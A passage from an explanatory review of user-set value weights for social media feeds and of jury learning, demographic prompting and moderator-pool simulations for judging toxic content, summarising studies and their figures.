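These methods can be combined. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a Bluesky tool with buttons on each post, filters, weights and plain-language requests, and tested it with two groups of seven and ten people. Pressing a button on a post takes almost no effort, but it records a reaction without the reason, and seven participants saw the system guess the reason wrongly. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. People cared more about whether they could see what a setting had done and undo it. Easy reactions also create work later, which Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt", because the stored rules accumulate and somebody has to remove those that no longer fit.

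In practice, people may not come back to do that. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Everyone could write down what they wanted more or less of. One group also got short prompts while watching, such as whether a borderline video fitted a preference. People in that group refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times, compared with 0.14 times in the group without prompts. People without prompts tended to forget the tool existed. Videos that people wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds and 20.3% of the other group's.

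The full version of Compass combined the prompts with automatically simulated viewing, which steered YouTube's algorithm. The comparison group had to start the simulation by hand and did so fewer than two times per person. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in feeds to the automatic steering, so their study is better evidence that people neglect settings than that reflection improves a feed. A weight that someone sets once may keep shaping their feed long after they stop agreeing with it.

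### Whether people recognise the feed they asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the Schwartz system by asking people to tell a value-ranked feed from X's own. In the first experiment, 141 Americans each filled in the questionnaire and compared four pairs of feeds. For each pair, the system took up to about 270 posts from the person's "For You" feed and ranked them by one of that person's top values, giving that value a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and were asked which feed contained more of the value.

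Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of the comparisons. Fifty-two people got all four right, whereas guessing would have produced about nine. The rate varied a great deal between values:

| Value | Comparisons | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 100% |
| Obedience to rules | 16 | 93.8% |
| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 72.6% |
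| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% |
| Wealth | 8 | 62.5% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Avoiding upsetting others | 17 | 47.1% |

The result for power means little, because a person guessing would get four out of four one time in sixteen. The results for independent thought and independent action are more informative, because so many participants ranked these values highly that they accounted for over a quarter of the comparisons. The method worked less well for these two values, which were harder to recognise than caring or equality. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that such values are hard to explain, or that X's feed already contains plenty of them.

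In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Depending on the group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. Using new batches of posts, they then tried to pick out the feed ranked with their settings. People who had changed one value succeeded 72.6% of the time, and people who had changed more succeeded 61.5% of the time. After that drop, adding values made little further difference.

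Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people who cannot tell the feeds apart choose at random, participants truly recognised their feed in about 45% of the comparisons with one value and 23% with several. The second figure is unimpressive for a system meant to balance many values. Part of the difficulty may come from comparing against X's ranking, which may already include some of what people ask for. In a follow-up with 37 people who had all 19 sliders, 69.4% of the answers were correct when the other feed was a random shuffle, against 61.0% when it was X's ranking.

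Kolluri and colleagues ran a similar test on Alexandria with three language models as judges. Given the user's weights and two feeds, the models picked the value-ranked feed 71.3% of the time. This checks whether the ranking follows the weights, but it shows little about what a person would notice.

Testing whether people recognize the values in a feed is useful because recognition can fail at any step, from defining a value to sorting the posts. But recognition does not show that people are better off, since someone who asks for humility may immediately recognize a feed that favors it and still find it dull. Both Schwartz experiments also took place in a single session, so they could not show whether people would choose such a feed for daily use.

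### How the feed changes

The 47 people with all 19 sliders produced 188 re-ranked feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared each with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from +1 to −1. The average was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs.

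Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, but the low correlation shows only that the new feed is different, not whether it is better. Randomly shuffled feeds would average about zero too. The weighted sum also ignores who wrote a post and how recent it is, which users may care about as much as its values.

They also measured how strongly each value appeared in the feeds, counting posts near the top more heavily. On a scale with a maximum of about 42, X's own order scored highest on hedonism (pleasure), at 8.9, and stimulation (novelty), at 7.1. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.1, and values focused on other people averaged 1.6. These scores fit the view that engagement ranking favours individual enjoyment, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking, because hedonism and stimulation were also the most common values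 among all the posts the researchers collected. The classifier is also weak on both values. Epstein and colleagues, however, compared promoted posts with the rest in their audit and found a tilt towards tradition, rules and security among followed accounts.

When people set their own weights, self-transcendence (the region of Schwartz's circle that includes caring and tolerance) rose by 4.5, openness to change by 3.8, and conservation and self-enhancement by 1.3 each. All four regions could rise together because the re-ranking moved posts that express many values up and posts that express few down. A post that expresses none of the values a user has weighted gets a total of 0 and falls below every post with a positive total. A friend's plain announcement that she has moved house could easily disappear this way. So could a post in slang that the classifier misclassifies, even if it matches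 what the user asked for.

### What people did with 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people while they used Alexandria on their own X feeds. Each started with one of the six source lists, not knowing there was more, and then got the full library. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library, mostly because they could find a value closer to what they meant. Everyone used the full library second, so practice may have contributed to this preference.

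The interviews also show how people learn to use weights. One participant's first settings brought up a lot of politics, so they worked out which values might be responsible, changed the settings and saw a clear difference. Another saw "obedient" in the list, thought of videos promoting traditional roles for wives, and realised they wanted to avoid that kind of content. Many participants had no particular values in mind for their feeds before using the tool, so weights may not simply record preferences people already have.

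In the experiment, 44 people got the full library and 213 got one of the six lists. On average, they re-ranked their feeds about seven times each. People with the full library each adjusted about 38 values, nearly half of it. Even the least popular value, "committing", was adjusted by 14 of the 44 people, and most values were adjusted by fewer than half. Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence that people need a large library. It is some evidence, but the session allowed only ten minutes of use after the first re-ranking. That is too little time to think hard about 38 values, so some of these choices were probably casual.

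On average, people with the full library gave positive weights to values such as "cheerful" (0.47) and "usefulness" (0.38), and negative ones to "spam, reposts, bots" (−0.33) and "restraint" (−0.25). The weight on "equality" averaged 0.50 among people with the short list that contained it, but only 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced it with more precise values, such as "tolerance" or "care, compassion, empathy". Alternatively, people with 78 values to consider may never have reached "equality". An average near zero can also mean that some people raised a value while others lowered it. Anyone who used these averages as default weights would have to distinguish values that users ignore from values they disagree about, because the two call for different treatment.

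The experiment recorded which values people chose and which they missed. It did not compare their satisfaction with the feed before and after, so the evidence that Alexandria makes people happier with X comes mainly from the 12 interviews.

### What a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum cannot express a user's wish for posts that combine two values. Suppose a user weights caring at 1 and achievement at 0.75 and ignores tradition. Of the three posts in the earlier example, B gets 5.5, A gets 5 and C gets 4.5. C comes last, although it is the only post with at least 2 points on both values. No pair of positive weights would put C first, because it would rank above A only if achievement had at least as much weight as caring, and above B only if caring had at least twice as much weight as achievement. A rule that ranked posts by the lower of their two scores would put C first.

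*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the same limit in AI training, where a weighted sum can never select some options even though no alternative beats them on every count. This does less harm in a feed, which shows many posts, than in a choice of one option. But if 200 posts compete for 20 places, posts that score high on some values and low on others could fill all of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that linear weights miss preferences for combinations of values, but defend the weights as an interpretable starting point that matches industry practice.

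Adding scores also lets a post's good scores on some values make up for a bad score on another. A user who sets power to −1 and both pleasure and novelty to 1 may want no posts about domination. But a post that scores 6 for power, 4 for pleasure and 4 for novelty gets a total of 2, and ranks above a harmless post with a total of 0. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* objects to such compensation where safety or legality is at stake. The practical remedy is a filter that removes a post whatever its other scores. Goyal and colleagues found that people, without prompting, used filters for firm limits and weights for matters of degree. One participant liked filters because they were "binary", and another avoided them for fear of missing something.

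Changing the weights cannot add a post that the platform has not already selected. Alexandria collects about 70 posts from the "For You" feed at a time, and the Schwartz system worked with up to about 270, all of which had already passed X's engagement ranking. The first Schwartz experiment skipped any value that no post in a person's feed expressed, so its 76.1% excludes those cases. If X rarely selects posts from a small community, a user who gives that community's values the maximum weight will still see few of its posts. Platforms could apply value weights earlier, when they gather candidate posts, but a browser extension cannot.

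### Whether conflicting values fit on one scale

Some pluralists would reject the weighted sum even if it had none of these faults. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure exists for ranking them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) draws on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang to make the related point that treating every conflict as one calculation of utility is misleading. A weighted sum requires a rate of exchange between values. The first user's weights make four points of tradition worth one point of caring, and a pluralist may deny that any such rate exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that arbitrary weights of this kind suppress a real conflict. It adds that written principles have the same problem, because applying them to a case still means weighing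 one value against another. If that is right, the plain-language interviews have this problem too.

A related complaint is that a weighted sum gives a definite answer even when a choice is hard because the options are incommensurable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona when one is better on money and the other on architecture. Treating ties as hard choices does not solve this, because if one of two tied posts gains a fraction of a point, it ranks first. A person who finds the two posts truly incomparable would probably still find them so after such a small change.

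The best reply is that weights put posts in order without measuring what the values are worth. A feed has to show some post first. Putting a caring post above a traditional one means only that this user wants to see it sooner, and the traditional post can come right after it. *Ethics2vec* (2025) takes a similar approach to decisions. It treats ethical criteria as incommensurable but still applies a weighted sum. It reasons that if a person endorses a set of decisions, some set of weights describes those decisions, so the weights summarise how that person chooses.

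Designers accept this compromise because the obvious alternative, *Pareto ranking*, can leave posts unranked. It places one post above another only if the first is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This needs no rate of exchange between values, but it cannot order A, B and C, since each beats the others on some value. Designers could instead reserve places in the feed for each value. That would guarantee a mix, but someone would still have to decide how many places tradition gets.

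Sometimes values that seem to conflict turn out not to when a user examines them more closely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition, refining one's values has some chance of revealing an option that is better on every value, so no weighing is needed. A user torn between staying informed and staying calm might discover that only breaking news causes the distress, and that weekly summaries are better for both. The interviews by Popowski and colleagues can lead to discoveries like this, as when a request for unbiased news became a request for calm, sourced updates with brief context. But the theorem establishes only a chance of finding a better option, and posts that provide it also have to exist.

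The reply that weights only order posts is convincing when people set weights for their own feeds, because they can move a slider if they dislike the result and most of the harm from a bad setting falls on them. It is much less convincing for a platform's default weights. A post may lose little by being ranked second, but almost nobody will see it if it is ranked three-hundredth. If a default trades a minority's safety for other people's freedom to insult them, somebody else has judged the minority's loss acceptable, even if the weight only changes the order of posts.

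## Predicting how particular people or groups would judge a post

Even a platform that sets one rule for everyone could estimate how the people affected would judge each post. It cannot ask them about hundreds of millions of posts a day, so researchers have trained models on a small number of judgements by known people to predict how those people would judge a new post. A designer can then see who would object to a decision and choose whose objections count.

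Most of this work concerns *toxicity*, a loose term for comments that people find insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene.

### How much a merged label hides

Toxicity classifiers do very well on the usual test, which compares their scores with the merged labels. Performance is measured by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. On a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, the best published model scored 0.95. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used each annotator's own opinion instead of the merged label, and measured performance fell to 0.73.

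The researchers first had to separate real disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in each annotator's own answers. The dataset included about 100,000 cases in which an annotator had rated the same comment again. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability $p$, two of their answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. On comments that split annotators roughly 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes $p$ about 17.6%. The researchers removed this noise from the split and treated the remaining disagreement as real.

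A better classifier would not recover the lost performance. Even an imaginary one that always predicts the majority's label scores only 0.73, because one label cannot match people who disagree with each other. It also matches only 49% of the individual "toxic" opinions. These figures depend on how much of the disagreement is noise, and a second way of estimating the noise raises the score to 0.81. The correction makes almost no difference on tasks where people mostly agree, such as identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where the imaginary classifier still gets 99.7% right.

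### Who gave the labels

A designer who wants to choose whose opinions count has to know who gave each label, and few datasets record this. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) introduced one that does. The researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and most people rated 20 comments. The researchers chose many comments that were likely to divide people, and all five ratings were identical for only 15% of the comments.

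About 71% of participants did not belong to a racial or ethnic minority, 16% identified as LGBTQ+ and 1% as non-binary. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a random comment as toxic. The odds ratio was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic comments, and 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, compared with those to whom it was not. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority made little difference (1.13), and gender made no clear difference.

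These are averages, and people within a group differ a great deal. Kumar and colleagues showed this with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, by searching for the best cut-off score for hiding comments. With one cut-off for everybody, 37% of decisions matched what individual participants wanted. Giving each age group its own cut-off raised this to 44%, the best result for any demographic trait. Separate cut-offs by LGBTQ+ status or by politics made no difference. Personal cut-offs raised the share of matching decisions to 68%, which Kumar and colleagues report as an 86% improvement.

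That improvement is probably exaggerated. The researchers seem to have fitted each personal cut-off to the same twenty or so ratings they then tested it on. The shared cut-off was also very poor. Its results imply that it hid nearly every comment, whereas hiding nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. A fairer test would predict people's ratings of comments not used in the fitting.

### How jury learning works

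*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used this dataset to build a model that predicts each annotator's rating separately. The model works much like systems that predict how a viewer would rate a film. Those systems rely heavily on other people's ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so this model has to work from the text.

It represents each comment and each annotator as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that training adjusts until they are useful for prediction:

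- The text embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets.
- The group embeddings represent traits such as gender, race, age, politics and religion. Everyone with a trait shares its embedding, so the model can draw on many people's ratings when one person has given only twenty.
- The annotator embedding belongs to one person and captures how that person differs from others in the same groups.

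A recommender network called a Deep & Cross Network combines the features to predict a rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). One part multiplies features together, so it can learn, for example, that a particular annotator is harsher than most people on comments about religion but not on other comments. The other part is an ordinary neural network that picks up less regular patterns.

The designer then specifies a jury, usually with twelve seats. A seat can require a single trait, such as being Black, or a combination, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. For each comment, the system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It does this 100 times with different annotators and takes the median of the 100 averages:

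$$v(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\in J_t}\hat y_j(x)\right)$$

Here $J_t$ is the $t$-th jury and $\hat y_j(x)$ is the predicted rating of comment $x$ by juror $j$. In the experiments, the comment counts as toxic if $v$ is at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic". The median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result. The system also reports how many of the sampled juries reached the same verdict, so a designer can distinguish a comment that 99 juries call toxic from one that 55 juries call toxic.

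For the coded insult that only a minority recognises, suppose the model predicts an average rating of 2.5 from minority annotators and 0.4 from everyone else. A 12-seat jury with one minority seat averages 0.58, so the insult stays up. With four minority seats the average is 1.1, and the insult counts as toxic. The minority can prevail with a third of the seats because the average reflects how strongly jurors object. If the jurors voted yes or no instead, as they do in this method when the task has yes-or-no labels, the minority would need seven seats.

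The system can find such tipping points automatically. A *counterfactual jury* is the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the system solves

$$\min_{p^*}\sum_k (p_k-p^*_k)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k p^*_k=12,\qquad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p^*_k s_k>1$$

where $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ has now, $p^*_k$ is its number in the new jury, and $s_k$ is the group's predicted rating. In the example, the answer is to give the minority three more seats. A user whose post disappeared could learn from this whether a slightly different jury would have kept it.

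Who fills the jury seats can also depend on the topic. In one example by Gordon and colleagues, six seats are fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". This gives seats to the people a comment is most likely to affect, without giving them extra seats for every other comment. But the system has to detect whom the comment concerns. If it relies on hashtags, a coded insult without one may not be sent to the jurors who would understand it.

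### How well it predicts people

Gordon and colleagues tested the jury learning model on 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives each comment the same score regardless of who is judging. A version of the model given the annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. Group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from learning about individuals. This is better evidence of variation within groups than the personal cut-offs, because the comments were new to the model.

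| Annotators | Standard classifier's error | Jury learning's error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier was much worse at matching Black annotators than anyone else, and jury learning removed most of that gap.

An error of 0.61 is still large when the line between toxic and not toxic is at 1, so the prediction for a single juror will often fall on the wrong side. For 550 comments with ten annotators each, averaging the ten predictions reduced the error to 0.27. If the ten errors had been independent, it would have been about 0.19, so the prediction errors are partly shared across jurors, and adding more jurors will not remove the shared part.

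### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform. Each moderator saw sample comments and filled twelve seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misread the "Other" option.

The dataset's annotators formed an implicit jury that was 74% White. The juries the moderators chose had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, or roughly nine of twelve seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. Most moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized the groups that the sample comments targeted. Twelve of the 18 moderators were White, so mostly people from outside the added groups decided how many seats those groups got.

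Jury learning predicted the judgments of the people on these juries with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. The juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones the original annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

Some of those reversals probably came from the change of model rather than from who was on the jury, since the comparison changed both. Jury learning was already more accurate than the standard classifier on the ten-annotator comments, where nobody had chosen the jury (an error of 0.27 against 0.41). To isolate the effect of the jury's composition, the researchers would have needed to run jury learning with the dataset's own mix of annotators too. They also measured only changes in labels and did not track effects on users.

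Jury learning cannot represent people who are missing from the data. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits. They also point out that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries so that others can object.

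### Asking a language model to play the part

Jury learning needs a dataset of labels from identified people, which is expensive to collect. In *demographic prompting*, which needs no such dataset, the designer tells a language model to judge a text as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education would, and uses the answer as an estimate of that group's judgement.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested this on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (September 2026). The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew.

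The researchers compared the full distribution of ratings, because an average can hide disagreement within a group. For example, four men and four women rated a comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. The two groups had the same average. When the researchers told Meta's Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top two points, so its estimate barely reflected the woman who found the comment very offensive.

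The measure of similarity counts how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one spread into the other:

$$s(p,q)=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for point $j$ of the scale and $q_j$ is the share of the group that chose it. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they are entirely at opposite ends of the scale. For the comment above, Llama scored 0.91 when answering as a man and 0.67 when answering as a woman.

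Without any profile, the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than those with less or more education. They matched men and women about equally well. Among *instruction-tuned* models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047. This gap is real but modest, like shifting 19% of the ratings by one point.

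Adding a profile to close such gaps had no average effect for the instruction-tuned models, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Telling a model to answer as a White person or a man brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, while telling it to answer as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved them further away. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. The pattern differed for education, with similarity rising for annotators with only a high-school education and falling for those with graduate degrees.

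Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each profile moved the models' offensiveness ratings with how far the group really differs from the average annotator, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

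The models exaggerated the real difference between Black and White annotators by about half, and they produced a difference for women that hardly exists. The researchers conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of who takes offence. Instruction-tuned models that raised their ratings also moved away from the human ratings in general, which explains how a shift in the right direction could still make the match worse.

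The same mechanism makes some of the successes look better than they are. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so nearly any increase in the ratings brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

Base models, which have not had the extra training, matched every group better when given a profile, but they started from a much worse match, so they are not an obvious replacement. Larger models matched people better overall but responded to profiles no better than small ones. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

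### More detail about the person

A profile of one or two traits is crude, so a fuller one might work better. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tested this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (July 2026) by trying every combination of the traits recorded in each of five datasets on five small open models. For toxicity, they used the same dataset as jury learning, which records eight traits and so allows 255 possible profiles.

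On toxicity, four of the five models agreed most with annotators when the profile had one to three traits. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the prompt gave LGBTQ+ status and politics. Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ+ status and the importance of religion. The profile with all eight traits was never the best. Luck explains part of this, since there are 28 possible pairs of traits and only one full set, and the best of 28 will usually score well by chance. But the full profile made most models significantly worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile. Adding race reduced one model's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101.

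Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the traits that best explain disagreement among people do not reliably help a model. A designer therefore cannot choose a profile by looking at which groups disagree. To find out whether a profile works, the designer has to compare its results with ratings from real members of the group, even though prompting was meant to avoid the work of collecting them.

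Perhaps the models lacked examples to learn from. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Some versions saw only the text, while others also saw the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

When the test used new texts but annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number did not improve them further. When the test used annotators the model had never seen, demographics hardly helped.

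Those two results are hard to reconcile if the model had learned how groups judge texts. Orlikowski and colleagues found the reason when they compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared theirs with others. Nearly all the benefit was for the unique ones. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model was learning her individual habits. The same may be true of the group-only version of jury learning, which was given up to seven traits and tested on annotators it had seen in training. If so, groups account for less than the third of the improvement that seemed to come from them.

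A person's past labels therefore predict their judgments much better than their demographics do. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which adding demographics improved predictions, while adding identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. The finding also limits jury learning, because its jurors are particular people who have already rated comments, and a designer cannot add a new juror by describing one.

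### Describing people by their values

Values might describe a newcomer better than demographics do. Occhipinti and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues (2025), who found that raters' values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexist texts by Jiang and colleagues (2024), in which attitudes to the subject mattered more than demographics.

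The toxicity dataset supports the same conclusion. Participants who said law enforcement should be most responsible for dealing with toxic comments had about twice the odds of rating a comment as toxic, compared with those who said the sender should be. This difference was larger than the one between LGBTQ+ participants and others. Among the demographic questions, the importance of religion had the strongest effect, and that question is arguably about values too.

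A jury could reserve seats for people with certain values, but this would change what the jury represents. A seat for "someone who thinks harassment is serious" could go to a person who has never been harassed. Once the designer has decided that an underrepresented group should have a seat, values seem most useful for predicting how a member of that group would judge a post.

### Whether contested posts matter more than groups

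*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these worries are overstated. The researchers had three language models label texts from four datasets and checked whether each label matched each annotator's. By far the best predictor of a match was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. Annotators' demographics mattered little, and the models did not consistently favor one group. They agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators on one set of toxic comments. In the regressions, the estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

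This conflicts less with the September 2026 test than it seems to, because Brown and colleagues put no profiles in their prompts. Their results describe only how the models judge by default and cannot show whether demographic prompting works. Both studies used the offensiveness and politeness datasets, and both found a modest tilt towards White annotators on them.

Two differences in design would also make the gaps in Brown and colleagues' study smaller. Brown and colleagues divided annotators into White and non-White, while Occhipinti and colleagues treated Black and Asian annotators as separate groups. Black annotators rated politeness higher than average and Asian annotators rated it lower by almost the same amount, so merging the two groups hides both differences. Brown and colleagues also counted exact matches with single labels, which ignores how far off a wrong label is.

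Contested posts matter partly because any single label for a post that splits five annotators three to two contradicts at least two of them, whether the losing side changes from post to post or is always the same people. Suppose a minority disagrees with everyone else about 5 posts in 100, all of them coded insults, and a model sides with the others each time. The model agrees with the minority on 95% of posts and with everyone else on 100%. These rates differ by only five percentage points, even though the model rejected the minority's judgment on every post that concerned it. A low average difference between groups is therefore much more reassuring for a researcher who wants a rough count of toxic comments than for a platform that has to protect particular people.

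### When a prediction can replace asking

The evidence is stronger for predicting the judgement of a jury than that of one person, and stronger for a person whose past ratings are available than for one known only by a description. If members of a group have rated enough similar posts, and the model's error for that group is small on posts it has not seen, their predicted average is a reasonable stand-in for asking them again. It is also practical to predict this average for every post, which will never be true of consultation. Demographic prompting does not meet this standard. Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using it as a substitute for recruiting annotators from the group, and its errors are worst for judgements of offence, where platforms would most want to use it.

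The consequences of a wrong prediction also matter. In an example by Gordon and colleagues, a small news-sharing site uses its jury to decide which comments human moderators should look at first. A mistake there wastes some time or delays a review. Automatic removal is riskier, so it would be sensible in that case to consult real members of the group whenever the sampled juries are closely divided.

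A close split among the predicted jurors will not reveal every mistake, because the predictions can all be wrong in the same way. Kumar and colleagues collected their comments in 2019 and 2020. If a new insult has appeared since then, no juror's past ratings cover it, and the model may confidently predict that even the people it targets would find it harmless. Resampling the jury cannot correct this, but asking a few of those people would. A platform that relies on predictions therefore has to keep collecting ratings from the groups it claims to represent, including ratings of posts that the model predicts are harmless.

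Some questions cannot be left to a prediction, even an accurate one. A model of jurors can only apply their old judgements to new posts, whereas the jurors themselves could hear an argument and change their minds, or object that the rule itself is wrong. The people in the toxicity dataset earned a dollar for rating about twenty comments in a survey. Nobody asked them whether a model of their opinions should help decide what other people may post, so a group could reasonably say it had not been consulted.

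## How the make-up of the judging pool decides who is protected

The *judging pool* is the people whose labels, reports or votes feed a moderation system. As with the coded insult, a small group can rarely outvote everyone else on a randomly drawn panel of five. A group that makes up 12% of the pool holds the majority on about 1.4% of posts. On the rest, its view prevails only if enough outsiders on the panel agree. If every member and 20% of outsiders want a post removed, the panel removes it about 16% of the time. That chance rises to 50% if 43% of outsiders want the post removed.

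Larger panels make this worse because their make-up is usually closer to that of the pool. With twenty reviewers, members of the group would form a majority in about four of every million panels.

### What different groups want removed

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, estimated how much the make-up of the pool matters in practice. They used 102,463 comments and 16,221 respondents from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, on which jury learning was built. Respondents had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether it should stay up, come down, or whether that depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only a clear "should be removed", which respondents chose in 15% of cases.

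They then compared people who had judged the same comment, holding age, education and politics constant. Differences between groups can only show up in comments that respondents disagreed about, so the probabilities below are well above 15%.

| Group | Compared with | Probability of asking for removal | Difference in toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men (0.30) | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) | Everyone else (0.31) | 0.33 | +0.28 |
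| Asian | White | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Black | White | 0.35 | +0.30 |
| Hispanic | White | 0.33 | +0.08 |

Women and Asian respondents asked for removal more often than men and White respondents, although they rated the same comments as slightly less toxic. A platform that collects only toxicity ratings would miss this difference. The order of the Asian and Black figures is doubtful because the regression behind them shows a larger effect for Black respondents.

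### Simulated teams of moderators

Gaps of two or three percentage points look harmless. To see what they add up to, Chen and Lee simulated moderation by teams of 20 respondents. Each run draws a team with a chosen mix, such as 90% men, and collects the comments that at least one member rated, roughly 600 of them. For each comment it picks one member who rated it and applies that person's recorded answer. Protection for group $g$ is the share of the toxicity it perceives that moderation takes away:

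$$\text{protection}_g=\frac{\bar T_g^{\text{before}}-\bar T_g^{\text{after}}}{\bar T_g^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\bar T_g$ is the average toxicity rating that group $g$ gives, first to all the comments and then to those still visible. If women rate all the comments at 1.0 on average and the visible ones at 0.8, their protection is 20%. Chen and Lee ran each mix 2,000 times.

As men's share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%, protection for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In pools with few LGB moderators, protection was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for other users. The two groups were equally protected only when LGB moderators made up roughly 40% of the pool. Protection for Black users reached nearly 30% when Black moderators dominated the pool, but it was the lowest of any racial group in almost every other mix of moderators.

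Chen and Lee also built four pools to match real populations: American adults, people who said they had done some moderation, people who had not, and Reddit's moderators, three-quarters of whom are men. The Reddit pool protected men better than women (15.0% versus 12.1%), while the pool of American adults protected women better than men (17.5% versus 14.9%). In all four pools, Black users had the lowest protection of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users got 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. They were less protected even in the pool of people with moderation experience, where LGB people made up 22%, well over three times their share of the general population in the survey Chen and Lee used.

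### Why a proportional pool does not protect equally

A simplified version of the one-reviewer simulation explains most of this. Let $p$ be a group's share of the pool, $a$ its protection when its own members decide, and $b$ its protection when outsiders decide. Its overall protection is then roughly

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

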